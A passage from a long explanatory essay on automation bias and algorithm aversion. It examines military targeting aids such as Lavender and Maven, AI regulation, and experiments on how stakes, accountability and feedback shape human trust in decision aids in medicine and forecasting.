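Superiors' decisions also affected preparations for the Minab strike. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalise targets. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for reducing civilian harm, and CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the Minab site, and the rules did not require such a review.

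Who is to blame also depends on which account is true. If officers had to make the key decisions themselves, as the Israeli military maintains, those who approved targets in 20 seconds failed in their duty. Their superiors are responsible if the officers had permission to skip the checks. The officers who spoke to +972 therefore had a reason to stress their orders, while the army has a reason to stress the officers' discretion.

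Better evidence could separate the two explanations.

| Evidence | If individual bias is the cause | If command policy is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Written orders | They require a real check | They allow approval without one |
| Officers' estimates of the error rate | Too low | About right |
| More time and an order to verify | Officers still approve many wrong targets | Officers reject many more of them |
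| The same wrong target, attributed to a human analyst | Officers reject it more often | Officers approve it about as often |

Armies could collect much of this because they hold the orders, and their software could record how long each review took. They could also plant known mistakes in training exercises, as Qazi and colleagues did in chatbot suggestions in Pakistan.

On present evidence, policy explains more of what the officers said about Lavender, because they reportedly knew how often it was wrong and said they were allowed to use it anyway. Minab seems to have involved both a false belief among staff and a process that gave them little chance to correct it. Policy can also shape trust over time. Patriot crews learned to trust their system because the Army trained them to, and an officer who approves hundreds of targets without checking may lose the habit of doubting them.

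### Rules that name automation bias

The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched, asks states to train personnel well enough to reduce the risk of automation bias, but it is not legally binding. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is binding and requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, which it calls automation bias. Article 14 can apply to medical software, but the Act exempts targeting systems and other AI used exclusively for military purposes.

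Both texts treat the problem as a psychological one that training or awareness can reduce. But training did not reduce omission errors among Skitka's students, and the CENTCOM staff reportedly made an omission error. Awareness also would not help an officer whose orders permit a 20-second review. A rule aimed at command policy would have to set a minimum standard of verification or a limit on acceptable error.

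In 2025 and 2026, a UN expert group worked on draft text that covers only autonomous weapons. Banner and Backbone quotes the UN's description of such a weapon as one that identifies, selects and engages a target "without intervention by a human being". Lavender and Maven don't meet that description as long as a person approves the strike, however briefly. More than 100 states wanted to negotiate a binding treaty, but the talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to do so, after Russia objected. In the final text, states are asked to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be binding, with 2028 as the target date.

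### Who was killed

Unlike an air-defence crew, the officers who approve these targets are usually in no immediate danger from a wrong decision. The people at the target suffer almost all the harm if the list is wrong. If officers reject a correct target, their own soldiers or civilians may be harmed later, which gives commanders under pressure a reason to tolerate errors in the list.

There is often time to check a target before striking it. The Patriot crew had a minute, but the Minab site had been on file for years and would still have been there a week later. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets is different from acting quickly in combat, especially when a country has chosen when to start the war.

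Officers get poor feedback on outcomes even though they can watch a strike as it happens. Maven's video can show that a missile hit the right building, but not whether the right person, or any militant, was inside. Minab was unusual because the building was a school, satellite images recorded its history, and weapons analysts could identify missile fragments. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours what had happened. When a bomb kills a man at home because he shares a militant's name, there may be no such evidence, and the only record of his identity may be the list used to target him. If the army counts everyone on that list as a militant, its records will overstate the system's accuracy.

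For the same reason, nobody outside these armies can calculate how much trust the aids deserve. The 10% figure for Lavender comes from unnamed officers, the 60% figure for Maven measures how well it recognises objects, and one known mistake among 1,000 targets in Iran does not give an error rate for the other 999.

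## Experiments that change the stakes or the feedback

Officers approving targets and radiologists reading mammograms work under such different conditions that comparing them cannot show which condition affects trust. An experimenter can change one condition and keep the rest the same, but the participants are usually students or members of the public, and the harm is usually imaginary.

### The same odds with different consequences

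In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023), 143 German students each played a businessperson who sells one of six services and decided whether an algorithm or human experts should provide it. For every service, the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the experts 60%. A card from a pack determined whether the choice succeeded, and success earned the student €4. Choosing the experts therefore reduced a student's average earnings by 40 cents.

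| Possible consequences | Services | Average gravity rating (0–10) | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | Driving, reading MRI scans, assessing criminal case files | 9.0 | 36 of 71 (51%) |
| Trivial | Matchmaking, choosing recipes, forecasting the weather | 6.5 | 51 of 72 (71%) |

The researchers had predicted the opposite, because people usually think harder about important decisions. They call the result "the tragedy of algorithm aversion", since people rejected the better option most often when a failure would do the most harm. The 20-percentage-point gap is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 36 points.

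The six services also differ in how common automation already is. Computers already produce weather forecasts, for example, while self-driving cars are still new. Filiz and colleagues compared all ten ways of dividing the services into two groups of three, and only the division by the gravity of their consequences gave a statistically significant difference. But the division by how common automation is came close to significance (p = 0.056), and six services are too few to separate the two explanations. The success rates also did not indicate how bad a failure would be. A student who pictured a self-driving car might have feared rarer but worse accidents.

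Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026) kept the task the same in a follow-up, *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*. They asked 150 students to choose between a management consultant and a computer program for advice on a business decision, again with success rates of 60% and 70%. Half the students read that the decision hardly mattered to the company, and the other half read that a failure could threaten its survival. When little was at stake, 13 of 75 students (17%) chose the consultant, compared with 23 of 75 (31%) when a lot was at stake.

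The difference of 13 points has a 95% interval from about 0 to 27 and a p-value of 0.056, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. Filiz and colleagues nevertheless describe the effect as significant, partly because it was stronger among the 99 business students, of whom 12% chose the consultant when little was at stake and 36% when a lot was. Subtracting these students from the totals shows the opposite effect among the other 51, with seven out of 23 (30%) choosing the consultant when little was at stake and six out of 28 (21%) when a lot was. The researchers suggest that business students were more familiar with this kind of decision, but the groups are so small that chance could explain the difference between them.

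Together, the two experiments make it likely that serious consequences put some people off algorithms, but the size of the effect is uncertain. They did not measure the opposite mistake, following a wrong recommendation, because no student saw a recommendation about a particular case. The experiments therefore cannot show whether high stakes reduce automation bias, and Romeo and Conti had little evidence on that question.

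Other studies disagree about the effect of stakes. The 2023 paper describes an experiment by Renier and colleagues in which an algorithm's mistake had minor or major consequences for someone, such as wrongly denying them a job or a loan. Participants wanted the algorithm improved equally strongly in both cases. In a small online experiment with 120 adults, Nguyen found that people trusted automated systems less when they perceived more risk and had less control.

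Some of the disagreement may come from the difference between attitude and behaviour. Fike and colleagues summarise an experiment by Fahnenstich and colleagues in which participants received advice from an AI or a human under different levels of risk. High risk lowered trust in the AI relative to the human, but had a smaller effect on participants' behaviour. A questionnaire alone would therefore have overstated how much the stakes affected reliance.

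The book *How Humans Judge Machines* offers a possible reason why stakes matter. In dozens of experiments, Americans judged machines mainly by the harm they caused, but also considered intentions when judging people. A doctor who makes a fatal mistake while trying to help therefore gets some credit that a program would not. Someone choosing on another person's behalf might expect more criticism for choosing the program, and expect that criticism to grow with the harm.

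### Whose health is at stake

The imaginary consequences in these experiments fell on customers or a company, and the students earned the same amount whether those consequences were serious or trivial. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) studied people choosing care for themselves. Across ten experiments, participants were less willing to use care from an AI than from a human with the same record. They would also pay more to switch from the AI to the human than from the human to the AI.

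Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, point out that the data from this work show patients preferring medical AI when it is better, although many people cite the work as showing that patients reject it even then. In three of the experiments, participants compared a human provider with a second provider, either another human or an AI. They answered on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured the second provider. These are the average answers when the second provider was an AI with a better record than the human.

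| Type of care | AI slightly better | AI much better |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer screening | 4.64 | 5.97 |
| Emergency triage | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Pacemaker surgery | 5.25 | 5.48 |

Every average is above 4, so participants preferred the better AI to the worse human. The provider's record had a larger effect than whether the provider was a human or an AI. Partial eta squared, a standard measure of effect size, was 0.45 to 0.48 for the record and 0.13 to 0.22 for the type of provider.

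Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, reply that they never claimed people always reject medical AI. They argued that participants preferred a better AI less strongly than they preferred an equally good human. Both readings fit the data, but they describe different behaviour. Participants valued the AI less, but a large enough advantage in accuracy made up for this, so algorithm aversion in the strict sense was not the typical response.

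Another of the experiments measured how much participants marked down a provider for being automated. They chose among providers that varied in type, accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and price ($20, $40 or $60), and the researchers calculated how much each feature affected the choices. The scores were −29.8 for an automated provider, 26.5 for accuracy and −2.2 for price. Being automated counted against a provider slightly more than accuracy counted in its favour, but the accuracies on offer differed by only six percentage points. Preferences also varied widely between participants. The standard deviation of the score for an automated provider was 52.2, so if the scores were normally distributed, about 28% of participants would have preferred the AI at equal accuracy and price.

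Longoni and colleagues attribute the resistance to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that an AI will overlook what is special about one's own case. They report in the abstract that the resistance disappeared when the AI's care was described as personalised, when the patient was someone else, and when the AI only supported a doctor's decision.

The finding about other patients is hard to reconcile with the German experiments, in which serious consequences for other people seemed to increase aversion. One explanation is that a patient may fear that an AI will misjudge her in particular, while a businessperson may fear being blamed if it harms a customer. Filiz and colleagues cite research by Utz, Wolfers and Göritz in which participants either made a decision or were affected by it. Their role made a difference in only one of three scenarios, the allocation of ventilators to COVID-19 patients.

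The finding about support for doctors is the most relevant to decision aids. Patients in these experiments objected to AI that replaced their doctor, so the results are weak evidence of how they would feel about a radiologist using a decision aid. More recent research is consistent with this. *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (Healthcare Purchasing News, 2026) reports that American adults gave the most weight to an AI's accuracy, but a clinician's presence made them 18.4% more likely to choose a visit that involved AI. Wadley, in *The algorithm will see you now*, adds that Food and Drug Administration approval and representative training data also increased trust.

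Patients' reactions also depend on what the AI recommends. In five studies described in the American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad*, people were less willing to follow an AI that told them they needed no medical care. This makes sense if a missed illness worries them more than an unnecessary appointment. Readers in the mammography experiments had the opposite problem, examining unmarked cancers less closely when they had AI prompts. The difference might be that patients bear the risk of false reassurance themselves, or that they don't have hundreds of other cases to get through.

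Some of the resistance to medical AI may be to the "AI" label rather than the advice. Digital Health Insights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025) describes a study in which 300 people rated medical answers without knowing who had written them. They found the AI's answers more trustworthy than the doctors', even when the AI was wrong. So someone could say in a survey that they distrust medical AI, yet accept its mistakes when they don't know the source.

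### Dating advice and stock prices

People's reactions also vary with the kind of task. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, ran advertisements for financial and dating advice from either a human or an algorithm. For dating, 2.1% of people clicked on the human's advertisement and 0.5% on the algorithm's. For finance, the figures were 1.8% and 1.6%. They conclude that people trust algorithms less with subjective tasks, which seem to depend on feeling or intuition, than with objective ones, which seem to depend on measurable facts.

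Clicks are behaviour, so in one respect they are stronger evidence than questionnaire answers, but a person who clicks risks nothing and shows only curiosity. The advertisements ran on Facebook, according to Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020). Facebook chooses who sees which advertisement, so the groups who saw each version may have differed.

In a more controlled experiment, participants predicted the value of a stock index with an algorithm's help. Some read that stock prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that they depend on feelings and intuition. The score for reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 in the first group and 0.22 in the second, though the task was the same. When participants also read about algorithms that compose music and recognise emotions, the scores were 0.40 and 0.36. So people's beliefs about a task and about what computers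 can do affect how much they rely on an aid, even when the aid stays the same.

Castelo and colleagues also report that people seem less willing to rely on algorithms when the stakes are higher, but they disagree with Filiz and colleagues about the importance of human skills. In Filiz's German experiment, students gave most of the trivial services, which included matchmaking, to the algorithm. Whether a service needed skills such as empathy made no difference to their choices (p = 0.99). These students knew the algorithm's success rate, while people who saw Castelo's advertisements had to guess how good a computer would be at dating advice. Knowing the success rate may remove much of the doubt, although Castelo and colleagues found that such evidence is less convincing for subjective tasks.

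The distinction between subjective and objective tasks probably explains little of the difference between medicine and the military, because both involve questions of fact, such as whether a shadow is a tumour or whether an aircraft is hostile. The distinction might matter more within a profession. A doctor who sees diagnosis as intuition may give a decision aid less weight than a colleague who sees it as calculation.

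Surveys that ask the same people about several uses of AI usually find that trust differs between domains. In a survey by Grzymek and Puntschuh, cited by Filiz and colleagues, people were less willing to let an algorithm diagnose diseases, assess credit, trade stocks or preselect job applicants than to let it check spelling, personalise advertisements or choose a travel route. The higher stakes of the first group may explain the difference, but so may people's experience, since computers already do the tasks in the second group for almost everyone, usually well.

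Such answers also poorly predict what people will choose. AIhub's *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision making* (2023) describes a Dutch study by Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen. People often object to algorithms in general, but participants who faced concrete choices cared mainly about the benefits and how much control they kept, and much less about whether a human or a computer made the decision.

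### Having to answer for the decision

People can also have something at stake when they must justify their decisions to others. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this in *Accountability and automation bias*, using a flight simulation like their earlier one. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than students who did not.

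Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and made some of them accountable for how they dealt with it. Being made accountable had no significant effect. When the researchers reanalysed the results, they found that pilots who felt accountable, whatever they had been told, performed better. Feeling responsible may make people check, or careful pilots may both check more and feel more responsible.

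Airline pilots already answer for the safety of their passengers, so an experimenter's instructions may add little to their accountability, whereas students in a laboratory normally answer to nobody. This would explain the difference between the two groups, but not why, according to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, reminding people that they were responsible for a hiring decision failed to reduce their reliance on an AI's faulty advice. Romeo and Conti reached a similar conclusion about responsibility in their review. But telling people they are responsible is a weaker measure than making them justify their decisions. A doctor, for example, is responsible for a report she signs even if nobody asks how she reached her conclusion.

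Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla argue in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people who must justify a decision examine information more critically and so pay more attention to an adviser's imperfections. If people hold an algorithm's imperfections against it more than a human's, accountability could reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. An experiment that looks only at cases where the aid is wrong would miss the increase in under-reliance.

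### After people see an error

In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), which gave the phenomenon its name, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to make forecasts, such as how well business school applicants would do. Some participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts and the true results. All participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose the model, even if they had seen it outperform the human.

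It is reasonable to think less of a forecaster after seeing it make a mistake, especially if one expected it to be nearly perfect. The participants were biased because they lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake, and so gave up the more accurate forecaster. Aghazadeh and colleagues cite several later studies in which people also penalised algorithms more than humans for errors.

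Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) seem to contradict this in *Algorithm appreciation*. They gave people advice on numerical estimates and measured how far it moved their answers, a measure called the weight of advice. The same advice had more influence when participants thought it came from an algorithm than from a person, although they could not see how the algorithm worked.

The participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, which removes much of the apparent conflict, since people may start with a high opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see errors. Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for the algorithm weakened when participants had to choose between its estimate and their own instead of another person's. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than the public did, which made them less accurate. In the 2023 German experiment, by contrast, aversion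 was no stronger for everyday tasks such as driving, though familiarity with such tasks differs from professional expertise.

In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) had students look at photographs of terrain around an American army base and decide whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave an answer. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after seeing it make errors, they came to distrust even a reliable aid.

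Students who received an explanation of why the aid might make mistakes trusted it more and relied on it more, even when it did not deserve their trust. The explanation would therefore have helped users who underestimated the aid but harmed those who overestimated it. Designers who test an explanation only with an accurate aid will not see that it can also make people rely too much on a poor one.

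### How trust changes over five trials

A simple rule shows how a few errors can lead people to distrust a good aid. Let trust be the user's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the chance that the aid is right. After each case she adjusts it:

new trust = old trust + rate × (observed performance − old trust)

Observed performance is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. The rate determines how far one case moves her estimate. This example uses a rate of 0.2 after a success and 0.4 after a failure to represent people who take errors more seriously than successes. The last column uses 0.2 for both.

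| Trial | The aid was | Trust if failures count double | Trust if both count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | Right | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 2 | Right | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 3 | Wrong | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 4 | Right | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| 5 | Right | 0.69 | 0.81 |

In the first trial, for example, trust rises by 0.2 × (1 − 0.80), or 0.04. In the third it falls by 0.4 × 0.872, or about 0.35. The aid was right in four trials out of five, as the user expected at the start, yet her trust ends at 0.69. After the error, she would need six correct answers in a row to regain the trust she had just before it. If she weighted successes and failures equally, her trust would end at 0.81, close to the aid's actual accuracy of 0.80.

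Over a long series of cases, her trust settles around an average of *p* / (*p* + *r*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the aid's accuracy and *r* is the rate after failures divided by the rate after successes. If failures counted double, an aid that is right 90% of the time would get an average trust of only 0.82. Skitka's students in the flight simulator estimated their aid's accuracy at 81%, although it was right 94% of the time. The rule would give that estimate if each failure counted about three and a half times as much as each success, but the experimenters' warning about the aid might have been enough to lower the estimate.

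Low trust can also become permanent. Suppose the user is right 65% of the time on her own and consults the aid only while her trust in it is above 0.65. After the third trial her trust is 0.52, so she stops. If she can learn how good the aid is only by using it, she will never see trials 4 and 5, and her trust will stay at 0.52. Hurricane forecasters avoid this problem because they can score the advice they rejected. Participants in the drone experiment by Holbrook and colleagues got no feedback, so they could not adjust their trust.

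Real people do not follow the rule exactly. Fike and colleagues cite research by de Visser, Pak and Shaw, which found that people do not necessarily lose trust in automation in the same way or at the same speed as they gain it. Some users blame a failure on temporary circumstances and carry on as before, which corresponds to a low rate after failures. This may explain why volunteers followed the guide robot after it got lost. The rate after failures therefore has to be estimated from observation, and it probably differs between people and situations.

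### Why accurate aids hide their errors

The rule also helps explain why people miss more of an aid's errors when it is consistently accurate, a pattern that Lyell and Coiera's review discusses. As the aid keeps succeeding, users trust it more and have less reason to check it. Most checks find nothing, so they seem like wasted effort, and unnoticed errors look like successes. If a user checks half the answers of an aid that is right 90% of the time, she will notice only half of its errors, so the aid will appear to be right 95% of the time. It will appear even more accurate if she then checks less often.

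Suppose users of a decision aid catch every error in the answers they check. If the aid is wrong in 20 cases out of 100 and they check 80% of its answers, they miss 20% of its errors, or four on average. If a better aid is wrong in only five cases and they check 10% of its answers, they miss 90% of its errors, or 4.5 on average. The better aid saves them 70 checks but doesn't reduce the number of errors they miss. Whether this is an improvement overall depends on how they use the time saved and how harmful the missed errors are.

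BrainFacts reports that in a study of knee scans, AI raised the accuracy of 40 clinicians looking for torn ligaments from 87.2% to 96.4%. The researchers attributed almost half the remaining mistakes to automation bias, or over-reliance on the AI. Clinicians therefore made mistakes on about 13% of scans without the AI and under 4% with it. Over-reliance caused mistakes on a little under 2% of scans, far fewer than the AI prevented.

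People who come to rely on an aid while it works well may become worse at noticing when it fails. In the Tech Policy Press commentary *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop*, a researcher describes their own experiments with AI assistance. Over time, people relied more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that helped them think. When the systems later gave incorrect guidance, those who had come to rely on them were worse at detecting even obvious errors. The commentary describes the experiments only briefly, so the size of the effect is hard to judge, but the results suggest that a one-afternoon trial could underestimate over-reliance.

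### When experience teaches

More experience with an aid does not guarantee better judgement about it. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) asked when an expert's intuition deserves trust. Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose quick judgements were often right, while Kahneman had studied errors of judgement. They agreed that the situation must contain reliable cues to what will happen, and that the expert must have had a long time to learn those cues from quick, clear feedback. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is not good evidence that either condition holds.

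The same conditions apply to learning when to trust a decision aid. Feedback alone can teach users how often the aid is right, but to know which answers to doubt, they also need cues that distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones. Experienced readers of brain scans had such a cue if they could see that the AI had flagged a normal variation in an artery. If wrong answers look just like right ones, practice won't help users tell them apart, and they can only decide whether to follow the aid in general.

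Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a physician who was famous for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was probably infecting them himself, and each new case made him more confident. Clinicians who treat patients after a sepsis alert have a milder version of this problem, because the treatment can affect the outcome they would use to judge the alert.

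In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute ran two experiments in which physicians worked with an AI that classified patients. The physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted the AI's suggestions, even though hospitals expect doctors to override such a system when they have information showing it is wrong.

Dietvorst and colleagues found the opposite. Their participants learned about the model's errors and then trusted it too little. The difference may lie in how people encountered the errors. A wrong forecast is obvious when it appears next to the result. A physician who already has the AI's classification in mind must first recognise that the evidence conflicts with it, and she may interpret the evidence to fit. Telling users plainly when an aid was wrong could therefore stop them from trusting it too much but lead them to trust it too little, unless they also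 learn how often it was right.
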